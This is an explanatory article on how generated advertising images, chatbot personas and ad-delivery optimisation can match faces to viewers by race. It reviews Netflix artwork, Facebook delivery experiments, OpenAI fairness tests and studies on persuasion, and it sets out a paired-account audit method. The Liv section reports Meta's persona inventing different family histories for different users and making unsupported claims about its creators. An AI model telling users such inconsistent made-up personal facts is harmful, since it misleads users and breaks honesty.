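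In a week-long trial on 10,000 products, each group saw only its own picture. Customers clicked on 1.54% of these advertisements, compared with 1.46% for the same system before the last step of training and 1.51% for a rival system that made pictures for all customers together. Tailoring to groups gained about three extra clicks per 10,000 views over the best untailored method. That gain is small per customer but could be worth a lot to a large retailer.

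The system changed backgrounds rather than people, and Lu and colleagues checked the output to keep portraits out. They write that they didn't use sensitive attributes as explicit inputs. But age, gender and marital status helped form the groups, and they instructed the language model during training to consider these attributes when describing a group's typical customer. If the system drew a person beside the shoes, the same method could choose that person's age and sex.

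The retailer can see which group received which picture, while a customer sees only one picture, labeled as AI-made. An advertiser using a platform's tool may be able to look through the versions without knowing who saw each one.

Other generated advertisements do contain people, and the default racial mix varies with the subject. Aghazadeh and Kovashka compared real advertisements from the web with ones that image models made from the same messages. About 73% of the people in the real advertisements looked white, compared with 56% to 70% for three image models given the short messages. In the real advertisements and those from two of the models, Black people generally appeared more often in campaigns about social issues, such as human rights and self-esteem, than in advertisements for clothes and shopping. Some of these categories contained very few pictures, so the overall figures are more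 reliable than those for single subjects.

To test whether AI models found some faces more persuasive than others, the researchers then made versions of an advertisement that differed only in the person's race or gender, and asked several models to pick the more persuasive of two. Versions with white people made up 27% of the winners picked by OpenAI's GPT-4o, compared with about 17% for each of the six groups in an even split. One model preferred a white woman to a Black woman because she looked "more elegant". Models that read a description of the picture instead showed no preference for white people. Of the three models that looked at pictures, two favoured women and one favoured men.

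No human judged how persuasive these advertisements were, so the results don't show what would persuade a customer. They matter because a company might use a model to choose among hundreds of versions before any customer sees one. The model's preference for white faces would then affect which versions customers saw.

Aghazadeh and Kovashka also tried to adapt advertisements to countries. Naming a country in the prompt often gave poor results, especially for countries that were rare in the data. Of the 13,172 real advertisements they sorted by country, 78% seemed aimed at the United States, Britain, Canada or Australia. Their method, which builds on Stable Diffusion 3, finds existing advertisements for the target country and feeds symbols from them into the image model. On an automatic score from 0 to 1, the pictures' fit to the country rose from 0.63 with Stable Diffusion 3 alone to 0.81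 with the new method, but the fit to the advertisement's message fell from 0.78 to 0.69.

The symbols included dragons for China, crescents for the United Arab Emirates and the Eiffel Tower for France. Aghazadeh and Kovashka warn about stereotypes and plan to ask people from the target countries what they want. Using such symbols adapts a picture to a locale, but many people in the country might still find the result silly.

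### Liv's family history

A persona usually begins as a written instruction that gives a chatbot a name, a personality and some facts about its life. The language model makes up whatever the instruction leaves out, and may make up something different in each conversation. Details about the user can influence what it makes up, even if the company never meant them to.

Meta's character Liv, whose profile described a "proud Black queer mama of two", described its family differently to different users. When the Washington Post columnist Karen Attiah asked about its parents in January 2025, Liv described a Black father from Georgia and a white mother with Polish and Irish roots, according to NPR's *Why critics say Meta's chatbot is 'digital blackface'*. Its replies to other users described an Italian American family, or one with Ethiopian and Italian roots. When asked how it celebrated its African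 American heritage, it mentioned Juneteenth, Kwanzaa and its mother's fried chicken and collard greens.

Liv may have adapted its family to what it guessed about each user, but these conversations don't establish that, because the same instruction could produce a different family each time by chance. Testing this would have required asking the question many times from accounts that suggested different backgrounds, but Meta deleted Liv's profile while Attiah was still chatting with it.

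Liv also wrote that its creators included no Black people and had treated white as a "neutral" identity. Like ChatGPT's explanation of Snyder's picture, these statements aren't evidence about the system's design, and Attiah said she didn't take them at face value. Better evidence would be the instruction itself, a record of changes to it, or testimony from the people who wrote it. Meta didn't respond to NPR's questions.

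Users discovered the inconsistency only because they posted screenshots and compared them. Someone who saw only their own conversation with Liv would have read about just one family. Meta could have prevented the inconsistency by writing a single family history into the instruction, though the model might still have departed from it in a long conversation.

### How OpenAI tested the effect of a name

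OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for separating the effect of a user's name from chance. The researchers took the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new answers, changing only the user's name. They used two randomly chosen names for each group, and a language model compared the answers for signs of harmful stereotypes.

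Chance differences between responses can look like stereotyping. Suppose a user asks for project ideas, and ChatGPT suggests teaching projects half the time and engineering projects the other half, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of random pairs of one woman and one man, the woman will get teaching and the man engineering, which looks like a stereotype. In another quarter, the woman will get engineering and the man teaching. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of ordinary ones, which correctly gives zero in this example.

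They also had to hide the names from the language model that compared the answers. When they told it which answer went to which group, it labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the groups.

The results are now dated, because they cover the ChatGPT models of 2024 and conversations from late 2023 and early January 2024. The study found no significant difference in the quality of answers. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs for ordinary prompts, but in more than 2% when the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote stories. Across tasks, the rate was about twice as high when the same name was in ChatGPT's memory as when it was in the user's custom instructions. Human raters largely agreed with the language model about gender, but much less about stereotypes of Hispanic people.

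OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) reports that stories for users with female-sounding names more often had female protagonists. Nobody had asked for this match, and some users might welcome it. The reported rate of harmful stereotypes would include it only if the rater considered it harmful, so a low rate doesn't mean that ChatGPT rarely matched characters to users. A test for matching has to record who appears, whether or not anyone objects.

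### Testing pictures with paired accounts

The same design works for pictures. A paired-account test sends the same request from accounts that differ in one viewer signal and compares the people who appear. OpenAI could replay private conversations, but outsiders can run this version with accounts of their own:

1. Choose one signal, such as the account name, and set up two sets of accounts that differ only in that. Use several names in each set, because any one name may also suggest an age or a social class.
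2. Write the prompts in advance and leave out every demographic trait. "Draw a doctor talking to a patient" will do.
3. Send the prompts from both sets over the same days and in random order, in case the company updates its model halfway through. Start a new chat each time, and stop earlier pictures from entering the account's memory.
4. Mix the pictures together. Raters who don't know which account produced a picture then record the apparent race, sex and age of the doctor and, separately, of the patient.
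5. Measure how far apart the two distributions are, and check whether chance could explain the gap.

Software can rate the pictures, but people should check its ratings. Mucher and colleagues compared an AI classifier with two human raters on 300 pictures and found substantial agreement overall but weak agreement about who looked Hispanic. If the raters don't know which account a picture came from, random mistakes will usually make a real difference look smaller rather than create a false one.

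Total variation distance measures the gap. If p(x) and q(x) are the shares of pictures in category x for the two sets of accounts, then:

TVD = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The example below uses invented figures for two sets of accounts, one with names like Hussain's and the other with names like Price's.

| Doctor's apparent background | Names like Hussain's | Names like Price's | Difference |
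|---|---|---|---|
| South Asian | 40% | 15% | 25 points |
| White | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| Other | 20% | 15% | 5 points |

The differences add up to 60 points, and half of that gives a distance of 0.30, which means 30% of the pictures in one set would have to change category for the two distributions to match. The distance has no direction, so the tester must also check that each group's pictures moved towards that group. They did here, since South Asian doctors were 25 points more common for names like Hussain's. Testing accounts with no name as well would show whether only one group's pictures had moved away from the default or both groups' had.

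Some distance between two sets of pictures will appear by chance. Even if a model draws male and female doctors equally often for everybody, two sets of 100 pictures will differ in their share of women by nearly six percentage points on average. A permutation test shows how large a distance chance can produce. The tester pools all the pictures, shuffles them into two new sets of the original sizes and recalculates the distance. After 10,000 shuffles, the tester counts how many gave a distance at least as large as the original. By convention, chance is an unlikely explanation if fewer than 5% did.

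The number of pictures depends on how small a difference the tester wants to find. Suppose 50% of doctors are women for one set of accounts and 60% for the other. The tester wants 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. A standard formula gives the number of pictures per set:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.6:

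n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 384

A slightly more careful version of the formula gives 388, so a tester should plan for about 390 pictures per set, or 780 in all. With only 100 per set, the tester would miss this difference about 70% of the time. Detecting a five-point difference, 50% against 55%, would take nearly 1,600 pictures per set.

These figures assume that every picture is independent. But pictures from one account may resemble each other, for example because the name on the account affects the model's output. In that case, the tester should shuffle whole accounts instead of single pictures, which takes more accounts. With two accounts in each set, there are too few ways to shuffle them for any gap, however large, to reach the 5% level. Each set needs at least four accounts, and more would be better.

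A clear difference between the pictures for the two sets of accounts shows that the signal had an effect, but not how. Someone inside the company can investigate how by rerunning the test with memory off, or by comparing the rewritten prompts for the two sets. An outsider can usually only rerun the test with memory off.

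## How optimising for clicks matches faces to viewers

A platform that shows the health insurer's six advertisements can match doctors to viewers using only records of clicks.

### Contextual bandits

The usual method is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns by trial which option works best for which kind of user. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts has to divide his coins between the machine that has paid best so far and the ones he has barely tried. Basilico (2018), in *Artwork Personalization at Netflix*, explained how the streaming service uses this method to choose among several images for the same film:

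1. Context: the system looks up what it knows about the occasion, such as the member's history, the device and the page.
2. Choice: it estimates how likely this member is to respond to each image, and usually shows the one with the highest estimate.
3. Reward: it records what the member does next. Watching and enjoying the film counts as success, while ignoring or abandoning it counts as failure.
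4. Update: it adjusts its estimates for that image, which changes what it shows to members with similar histories.
5. Exploration: on a small share of occasions it tries a different image, because an image that did badly at first may only have been unlucky.

In Basilico's example with three images, members had played the film after 2 of 4 showings of the first image, 0 of 2 of the second and 1 of 3 of the third. The first image is ahead, but with so few showings the order could easily be chance. If the system picks at random 10% of the time and otherwise shows the leading image, it will show the first image about 93% of the time and each of the others about 3%.

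This example has no context, so the system favours the same image for every member. In the contextual version, the system fits a separate model for each image to predict the reward from the member's history. Members with different histories can then get different images.

### How viewing history can stand in for race

Suppose a film has two promotional pictures, one showing its Black actors and the other its white actors. Its 1,000 viewers fall into two equal clusters by viewing history. One cluster is 60% Black and the other is 10% Black, but the system has no information about anyone's race.

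| | Cluster A | Cluster B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black viewers | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Other viewers | 200 | 450 | 650 |
| Picture the cluster clicks most | Black actors | White actors | |

The system shows each cluster of viewers the picture they click most. The picture with Black actors therefore goes to 300 of the 350 Black viewers, or 86%, and to 200 of the 650 others, or 31%.

Invented click rates show how the clusters could come to differ. Suppose Black viewers click on the picture with Black actors 10% of the time and on the other picture 6% of the time, while everyone else clicks on them 6% and 8% of the time. If s is the share of a cluster that is Black, the cluster's click rates are:

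Picture with Black actors: 10s + 6(1 − s) = 6 + 4s

Picture with white actors: 6s + 8(1 − s) = 8 − 2s

The first rate is higher whenever s is more than one third. In cluster A, s is well above that, and in cluster B it is well below, so after enough clicks the system will settle on a different picture for each cluster.

This can happen even if viewers don't prefer their own race. Cluster A might consist of people who like a particular comedian, who appears in the picture with Black actors. If Black and white fans click on that picture equally often, the figures are still 86% and 31%, because they depend only on who is in each cluster.

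### The dispute over Netflix artwork

In October 2018, the writer and podcast host Stacia L. Brown asked on Twitter whether other Black Netflix users were seeing posters that featured Black cast members. Netflix had advertised the film *Like Father* to her with a picture of two Black supporting actors, Leonard Ouzts and Blaire Brooks, although its stars, Kristen Bell and Kelsey Grammer, are white. Brown estimated that Ouzts and Brooks had perhaps ten minutes on screen between them. She then found similar pictures for other titles, including one of Chiwetel Ejiofor for *Love Actually*.

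Netflix denied using race. "Reports that we look at demographics when personalizing artwork are untrue," a spokesperson said in a statement that TheWrap (2018) published. The company said that it didn't ask members for their race, gender or ethnicity, so it couldn't use them, and that it used only a member's viewing history.

Brown's complaint and the denial could both be accurate. If she had watched many films with Black leads, a system that used only her viewing history could have learned to show her Black actors. Axios' *The pitfalls of online personalization* similarly said at the time that it was hard to tell whether the algorithms had picked up viewers' preferences for minority actors. Netflix did intend to use preferences for particular actors. Basilico's talk, a few weeks after the dispute, listed "preferences in cast members" among the ideas behind personalised artwork.

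Brown's screenshots can't establish how common the pattern was. She picked out the examples while scrolling, and some pictures reach a viewer by chance through exploration. Several such pictures on one account are less likely to be chance than one, but a proper test would compare many accounts. Netflix says it doesn't ask members their race, so to make that comparison it would have to estimate race, for example from names and addresses.

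In a later academic study, *Under the Cover of Blackness*, Gershon (2026) created Netflix profiles with different invented viewing histories and compared the artwork they received. The artwork differed in whether Black characters appeared and in how they were presented, including the colour palettes, composition and facial expressions. These differences sometimes reproduced stereotypes and sometimes undermined them. Because an invented profile has no race, the study supports the idea that viewing history can be enough to change how Netflix presents Black characters. Gershon describes the study as an exploratory pilot, and it doesn't measure how often real Black members see matching faces.

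Netflix's system has also changed since 2018. It used to represent each image by an arbitrary ID number, so it had no information about a new image until members had responded to it. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (Kong, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that also uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts an image into a list of numbers representing its content. If a member has often responded to artwork featuring a certain performer, the system can favour images of that performer for a new title from launch day.

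Kong and colleagues mention tastes for performers, visual themes and colours, but not for race. Still, numbers that encode a performer's appearance probably also encode skin colour and sex, so the same process could extend a viewer's preference for one Black actor to other Black actors. Netflix could test this fairly easily, because it already shows randomly chosen images to a small share of its traffic.

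Even small improvements are worth a lot to a company of this size. During the launch of a new television home screen, members with the new system watched 0.184% more than those with the old one. Kong and colleagues calculate that this would amount to roughly 350 million extra hours a year.

### Ads that find their own audience

Netflix starts with a viewer and picks an image. An advertising platform can do the reverse, starting with an advertisement and picking its viewers. This is ad delivery, the platform's own choice of which eligible users see an ad after the advertiser has set the target audience. Facebook makes the choice through an automatic auction each time a user has a free advertising slot, and ranks the competing ads by a total value:

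Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is a prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. If the bid is $1 and the prediction is 3% for one user and 2% for another, the first part of the formula comes to 3 cents for the first and 2 cents for the second, so the ad will win more auctions for users like the first. If the prediction depends on the face in the ad, the face also affects who sees the ad.

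*Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization* (Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues, 2022) tested this with over $2,800 of Facebook ads. Within each experiment, the ads ran at the same time with the same budget and targeting, and in the main experiments only the picture differed.

Facebook doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see their ads, but it does tell them which state those people are in. Kaplan and colleagues used the state to infer each viewer's race. Florida and North Carolina publish voter records that include self-reported race, and Facebook lets advertisers upload a list of people to target. The researchers uploaded one list of white voters from Florida and Black voters from North Carolina, so they could count anyone who saw the ad in Florida as white.

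They also ran every ad with a reversed list, containing Black voters from Florida and white voters from North Carolina, and added the results together. This prevented differences between the states from looking like differences between races. Less than 1% of showings were outside the two states, so travel was unlikely to cause much error. The lists contained equal numbers of Black and white voters and of men and women within each age group.

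The first experiment used 100 stock photographs of Black and white people, from children to the elderly, to advertise a careers guide. Ads showing Black people reached audiences that were 73.8% Black on average, compared with 56.3% for ads showing white people. Both figures are above 50%, possibly because the groups use Facebook differently or because other advertisers were bidding more for white users. But every ad faced the same conditions, so the 17.5-point gap is evidence that the race of the person pictured affected who saw the ad.

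Stock photographs also differ in clothes, lighting and expression, so Kaplan and colleagues made synthetic faces with StyleGAN 2, an image generator. They generated 50,000 random faces, used software to label the apparent race, sex and age of each, and worked out which changes inside the generator corresponded to each label. They could then change a face's apparent race while leaving most of the picture unchanged. The control was imperfect, since making a face look female also tended to make it smile more.

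With these synthetic faces and an audience under 45, ads showing Black adults reached audiences that were 81% Black, compared with 50% for ads showing white adults. After allowing for the sex and age of the person shown, a Black face raised the Black share of the audience by 23.4 percentage points with synthetic faces and 25.3 points with the stock photographs, which the researchers had also run for an audience under 45. The similarity suggests that the person's apparent race, rather than the clothes or background, caused most of the effect.

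### When the face in the ad doesn't match the viewer

The pattern for age and sex was less regular. Ads with elderly people reached older audiences than ads with younger adults did (80.5% of viewers were 45 or over, compared with 70.5%). But ads with children went mostly to women, and ads with teenage girls went mostly to men. Men over 55 saw a disproportionate number of ads with young women. Kaplan and colleagues found that pictures of women reached more women when the audience was under 45, but not when it included all ages.

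Optimisation selects viewers who are likely to respond, whether or not they resemble the person in the picture. Matching by race was a by-product of predicting responses, and so was showing pictures of teenage girls to men.

Kaplan and colleagues then put the synthetic adults into ads for 11 kinds of job, from doctor to taxi driver. The job had a large effect on who saw the ad, and the face had a smaller one. On average, a Black face raised the Black share of the audience by 10.5 points, with a larger effect for women (14.1 points) than for men (7.0 points). Sex had no consistent effect. For some jobs, the gap was much wider. An ad for work in the lumber industry reached an audience that was 55% Black with a Black man's face and 28% Black with a white man's.

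Income might explain part of the racial difference, because Black Americans are poorer on average. The researchers repeated the stock photograph experiment with voters chosen so that each group's postcodes had the same distribution of poverty. A Black face still raised the Black share, by 8.5 points. But Facebook rejected many of the ads, leaving only 24 pictures, so this smaller figure doesn't show how much of the original gap was due to poverty.

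The study covered one platform, two racial groups and simple portraits, and its data is more than four years old. Meta has since rebuilt much of its advertising system, so the effect today could be larger or smaller.

### Later evidence

No direct repeat of the experiment with faces seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest later test is *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024), which compared Meta ads for for-profit colleges, whose students were more often Black, with ads for public universities. When the ads showed only a campus or a logo, the Black share of the audience was 7 percentage points higher for one for-profit college than for the public university it was paired with. The gap was 11 points with the schools' real ads, which showed a Black face for the for-profit college and a white face for the public university. All three pairs of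 schools had larger gaps with the real ads. Those ads also differed in other ways, so the faces may not account for the whole increase.

More recent work, which doesn't involve faces, confirms that ad delivery is still skewed. In *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) studied a US state government's Google ads for a website that helps people start businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, but in 2024 the ads went consistently more often to users Google labelled male. Corpus and Koenecke point out that predicted relevance is only one possible cause. Groups also differ in how often they engage with ads at all, and women can cost more to reach because more advertisers compete for them. Competition can't explain the gaps that Kaplan and colleagues found between faces, because their ads competed for the same people at the same time.

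Optimising for clicks can also lead a system to show everyone the same kind of face. Sehgal and Svirsky (2024), in *Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising*, ran Instagram ads for wedding photographers with light-skinned and dark-skinned models. In pictures of whole couples, about 18% of viewers liked the ads with either group of models. In close-ups, where skin was more noticeable, 30.8% liked the ads with light-skinned models and 24.1% liked those with dark-skinned models. When ads with light-skinned and dark-skinned models shared a budget, Meta's tool spent about 64% of it on the ads with light-skinned models.

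The outcome depends on whether the system optimises clicks across the whole audience or for each viewer. In the example with two clusters, a tool that picked one picture for everybody would choose the white actors for any audience that was less than a third Black. Black viewers would then see fewer faces like their own than with personalised pictures. Sehgal and Svirsky couldn't see their viewers' race, so their results don't show whether Meta also matched the pictures to viewers within each share of the budget.

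### Why deleting the race field doesn't stop the matching

The system in the two-cluster example had no race field to delete. With perfect data on race, it would show each viewer the picture their group prefers and get 87 clicks from the 1,000 viewers. With only viewing history, it gets 81. If it had to show everyone the same picture, the better one would get 74. Viewing history alone therefore provides just over half of the extra clicks that race data would, and the system will use it to get them because it maximises clicks.

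A company could also delete viewing history, but the system might then find a similar pattern in postcodes, devices or the time of day. Each deletion usually weakens the match between faces and viewers, but deletion is certain to end it only if the company removes everything that correlates with race, which would leave very little to personalise with.

Meta's ad delivery system can sort pictures of people roughly by race even if the advertiser doesn't label them and Meta has no category for race. In Northeastern University's *Facebook's ad delivery algorithm is discriminating based on race, gender and age* (2022), Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the researchers who worked with Kaplan, said that the system recognises a kind of person that Black users are more likely to engage with, so "effectively, it is doing race classification on pictures of people".

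When Kaplan and colleagues ran their job ads, Facebook had already stopped advertisers from targeting such ads by age, gender or race. The researchers declared theirs as job ads, and the skew still appeared. On their project website, they refer to the "futility" of removing sensitive targeting features. Such limits prevent an employer from deliberately excluding Black users, but they also give the delivery system more control over who sees an ad and take away a tool that an advertiser could use to correct the skew.

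Corpus and Koenecke corrected a skew by using demographic labels. They split the government campaign's budget between ads for users Google had labelled male, ads for users it had labelled female, and ads that could reach users with no label. This reduced the skew and cost less than splitting the whole budget by gender. Meta's correction system for housing, job and credit ads, introduced after a legal settlement, likewise adjusts delivery by comparing the people who see an ad with those eligible to see it. A company that wants to stop matching by race may therefore need at least an estimate of its viewers' race, if only to check whether it has succeeded.

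### What changes when a generator makes the faces

Until recently, an optimiser could choose only among pictures that somebody had made. Basilico noted that each image costs money and that adding more brings diminishing returns. Netflix was also limited by a film's cast, and could show Brown two Black actors from *Like Father* only because they were in it. An image generator removes both limits. It can produce pictures of a thousand different customers for a shoe advertisement in an afternoon. It could also add a person to a film's artwork who never appears in the film, which would strengthen the charge of deception.

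Testing a thousand faces on viewers is much harder than making them. A tester needs about 11,000 views of each picture to reliably distinguish an 8% click rate from a 7% one, according to the formula for paired accounts. A thousand faces would therefore take about 11 million views. A bandit algorithm needs fewer because it soon stops showing the weakest pictures, but a small advertiser still couldn't afford the views.

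A model that predicts clicks from a picture's content, like Netflix's new system, avoids this problem because it can score a new face by comparing it with faces that similar viewers clicked on before. Any racial pattern in those earlier clicks then affects the new face's score from its first showing. If the company uses a general AI model to judge the pictures instead, the model's own biases also affect the choice, such as the bias towards white faces that Aghazadeh and Kovashka found.

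The results can also be used to train the generator itself. Lu and colleagues trained theirs on the predicted preferences of customer groups, though only to draw backgrounds. *Design Your Ad* (2026) goes further and generates advertising images and text for individual users from their past behaviour. If this kind of training were applied to images of people, the optimiser would design faces as well as choose them. Kaplan and colleagues had to search StyleGAN 2 for the changes that altered a face's apparent race. A generator trained on clicks could learn to make the same changes with no label for race anywhere in the system, because pictures with those changes got more clicks from one group of viewers.

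Generating a new face for every viewer would also make the matching harder to detect. An auditor can count who saw each of two pictures of a film's cast, but would have to judge the apparent race of thousands of generated faces before comparing them with the people who saw them.

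## Whether people are persuaded by faces like their own

When a platform matches faces to viewers, it does so because similar viewers clicked on similar faces before. A click shows interest, but it doesn't show that the viewer trusts the person depicted, believes the message or buys anything. Psychologists and marketing researchers have tested those effects since the 1950s, often by showing people the same advertisement with either a Black or a white model.

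### Four explanations and what they predict

The simplest explanation is perceived similarity. People tend to like others who seem similar to them, and race, sex and age are the first similarities they notice in a photograph. If similarity were the only cause, white viewers would prefer white models about as much as Black viewers prefer Black ones.

Trust is a more specific explanation. A viewer may expect a doctor or lender of their own background to understand their situation and not take advantage of it. A matching face should therefore matter most to groups that doctors or lenders have treated badly, and when the stakes are high. For example, the face shown should affect a Black borrower's choice of mortgage more than a white shopper's choice of socks.

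Identification means viewers imagine themselves in the depicted person's place. According to distinctiveness theory, people think most about the traits that set them apart from those around them, so minorities should identify more strongly with a matching face. In *A tale of two cities*, Deshpandé and Stayman (1994) found that both minority and majority consumers preferred spokespeople of their own ethnicity, and more so in cities where their group was outnumbered. If Hussain moved to Price's village, she might therefore respond more to a South Asian doctor.

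The fourth explanation is that a face, or something the viewer saw just before it, can remind viewers of their ethnicity, and they then react to the advertisement as members of a group. Majority viewers seldom think of themselves in ethnic terms, so a reminder should affect them less.

### Experiments on how a match works

Aaker, Brumbaugh and Grier (2000) ran three experiments on what happens when an advertisement aimed at one group reaches another. Newswise's *When a Hit Is a Miss* gives the example of a beer commercial with a "Swedish Bikini Team", which the brewer withdrew after women's groups objected. In the first experiment, advertisements aimed at a viewer's own group improved reactions more among minority viewers, such as Black or gay people, than among majority viewers. Majority viewers reacted worse than minority viewers to advertisements aimed at another group.

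In the second experiment, minority viewers liked a targeted advertisement because they felt similar to the person in it, while majority viewers liked one because they felt it was meant for them. A familiar setting or piece of music can give a majority viewer that feeling without a matching face. These results also suggest a risk in guessing viewers' demographics, since a viewer whom the system misclassifies gets an advertisement meant for somebody else.

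*What we see makes us who we are* (Forehand and Deshpandé, 2001) tested the explanation based on attention. Participants who saw an advertisement that drew attention to ethnicity just before the one being tested were more likely to mention their own ethnicity when describing themselves. Asian participants who saw the earlier advertisement also responded more favourably to Asian spokespeople. In a second experiment, the earlier advertisement improved responses to spokespeople of the viewer's own ethnicity only when the viewer belonged to a minority. The effect of a matching face can therefore depend on what the viewer saw just before it.

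### What decades of advertising experiments add up to

*White Americans’ preference for Black people in advertising has increased* (Lenk, Hartmann and Sattler, 2024) combines 62 American studies from 1956 to 2022, with 10,186 Black and white participants. It measures each preference with Cohen's d, the difference between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary.

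Black viewers preferred Black models by a d of 0.50, or half a standard deviation. If one Black viewer sees the Black model and another sees the white model, the first will give the higher rating about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the model's race made no difference. White viewers preferred white models by a d of only 0.08, which could be due to chance.

White viewers' preferences changed over time, which the average doesn't show. Lenk and colleagues estimate with a statistical model that white viewers preferred white models by 0.34 in 1956 and Black models by 0.14 in 2022. The estimated preference crosses zero around 2002, though the exact date depends on the statistical assumptions. Black viewers' preference showed no significant trend.

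This pattern fits identification and distinctiveness better than a general liking for similar people. But race alone predicts a viewer's response poorly. White viewers who scored low on anti-Black prejudice preferred Black models significantly more than those who scored high. Black viewers who identified strongly with their ethnic group preferred Black models more strongly. A system that guesses only race has no information about either trait.

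The 0.50 may also be too high for advertisements on a phone. In experiments that Lenk and colleagues classified as online, the preference for Black models was about 0.3 lower than in otherwise similar experiments.

A second meta-analysis, by Eisend, Rößner and Hermann, covers 155 studies from 21 countries. European University Viadrina's *Diversity in advertising does no harm* (2025) reports that showing ethnic minorities in advertisements had a small overall effect, but that minority viewers responded much more positively than majority viewers. The researchers concluded that including minorities doesn't put majority customers off, but the title is slightly too reassuring, because majority viewers reported more negative thoughts and fewer positive ones about these advertisements.

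The same analysis found that models from higher-status minority groups appealed more to majority viewers and less to minority viewers. The researchers measured status by the ethnic group's average income and education in the United States, not by the job of the person pictured, so the finding is not an argument against showing Hussain a South Asian doctor.

Most of these studies compare a minority model with a majority one, which leaves open whether an advertiser should match each group separately or show a mixed group to everyone. In *The effect of ethnic-specific versus ethnic-diversified advertising*, Becerra found that young American adults responded better to advertisements specific to one ethnic group than to diverse ones. White participants responded better to their own group's advertisement than Black or Hispanic participants did to theirs, which conflicts with the pattern Lenk and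 colleagues found. An average over 66 years doesn't establish how a particular audience will respond to an advertisement.

### Mortgage advertisements and AI-generated families

*TV Advertising Effectiveness with Racial Minority Representation* (Kim, Jiang and Thomadsen, 2023) examines real decisions, unlike experiments in which people rate advertisements without spending their own money. The researchers linked American television advertisements for mortgage refinancing with the lenders that 2.89 million borrowers chose from 2018 to 2021. They used software to classify the race of the people in each advertisement and a statistical method to remove, as far as possible, the influence of the wording and other visual features.

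When minorities made up 15% of the people in a lender's advertisements, 10% more advertising brought the lender about 0.37% more customers. When they made up 25%, the same increase brought about 0.42% more. The higher share made advertising 22% more effective for minority borrowers and 11% more effective for white borrowers. These percentages sound large because television advertising has little effect to begin with.

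Lenders chose whom to show, so some unmeasured difference between the advertisements could explain part of this result. Kim and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 2,796 people. They used the image generator Midjourney to make pictures of white, Black and Asian families who had supposedly refinanced with a fictional lender. Each participant saw one randomly chosen advertisement and rated how likely they were to apply, from 1 to 7.

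| Viewers | Saw only white families | Saw at least one minority family |
|---|---|---|
| White | 4.68 | 4.78 |
| Minority | 4.53 | 4.84 |

Chance could explain the difference for white viewers, but probably not the one for minority viewers. If every white participant had seen white families and every minority participant had seen minority families, the overall average would have been 4.72. It would have been 4.80 if everyone had seen minority families, so matching white viewers to white faces would have gained the lender nothing.

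The families were synthetic and the viewers' race was self-reported, which makes this one of the closer tests of the practice. But it isn't quite a test of matching, because Kim and colleagues put all minority viewers in one group. An Asian participant who saw a Black family was counted together with a Black participant who saw one.

The experiment also suggests that similarity was only part of the cause. Minority viewers agreed more that the lender "caters to people like me" when they saw minority families (4.79 against 4.13). But participants as a whole found these advertisements fresher and the lender fairer. The freshness will fade if every lender runs similar advertisements. *Diversity in Advertising in Times of Racial Unrest* found that reactions to Black models in online advertisements improved after the murder of George Floyd in 2020, but the improvement disappeared within months.

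Politics mattered more than race. Liberal participants were more likely to apply after seeing minority families (4.86 against 4.46), while conservatives were less likely to (4.86 against 5.05), though that second difference could be due to chance. An optimiser using such responses might therefore choose faces based on the viewer's politics, and match some viewers by race only as a side effect.

Other field evidence points in a different direction. In Sehgal and Svirsky's Instagram experiment, for example, close-ups of lighter-skinned couples received extra likes. Liking a wedding photographer's photos is different from applying for a mortgage, and neither result will necessarily carry over to other products.

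### Blending a voter's face into a candidate's

In *Facial similarity between voters and candidates causes influence*, Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues (2008) tested a much finer similarity than race, sex or age. They used morphing software to blend photographs of more than 1,000 American voters into photographs of politicians, subtly enough that voters didn't notice their own features in the candidate's face.

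One of the three studies used Charlie Crist and Jim Davis, who ran for governor of Florida in 2006. Another used George W. Bush and John Kerry, whom voters already knew well, and the third used possible presidential candidates for 2008. Voters favoured candidates whose faces had been blended with their own, most clearly when the candidate was unfamiliar. With Bush and Kerry, the blending mainly influenced independents and people with weak party loyalties.

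Good Authority's *Do voters choose candidates who look like them?* argues that the findings also show that a candidate's appearance has limited influence. In a real campaign, voters would also learn the candidate's party and policies, and see unaltered photographs elsewhere. An unknown brand's synthetic spokesperson resembles the unfamiliar candidates more closely, because the viewer has no other picture of the spokesperson for comparison.

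This technique needs a photograph of the viewer rather than a demographic guess, so two white men of the same age would each see a different face. An assistant with access to someone's photo library could do the same with an image model, but one that had inferred only "South Asian woman, forties" could not. The study is therefore evidence about what a system could do with stored photographs, not about matching by race.

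### Doctors who really share a patient's background

Medical studies offer some of the best evidence that a shared background changes behaviour. In *Does Diversity Matter for Health?* (2019), Alsan, Garrick and Graziani invited Black men from barbershops and flea markets in Oakland, California, to a free clinic. More than 600 came, and the researchers randomly assigned each to a Black or a non-Black male doctor.

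Patients first saw a photograph of their doctor on a tablet and chose which preventive services they wanted, such as a cholesterol test or a flu vaccination. They then met the doctor and could change their minds. The doctor's race made no significant difference to the choices patients made from the photograph alone. After the meeting, patients with a Black doctor were 47% more likely to agree to diabetes screening than those with a non-Black doctor, and 72% more likely to agree to cholesterol screening.

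Patients also talked more about their health problems with Black doctors, which suggests that the conversation mattered, not just the face. The clinic had only 14 doctors, so some of the difference may come from individual doctors rather than race. But patients had already seen the same doctors' faces on the tablet, with no effect. The experiment is therefore poor support for giving a stock picture of a doctor the viewer's race, though advocates of matching could easily cite it.

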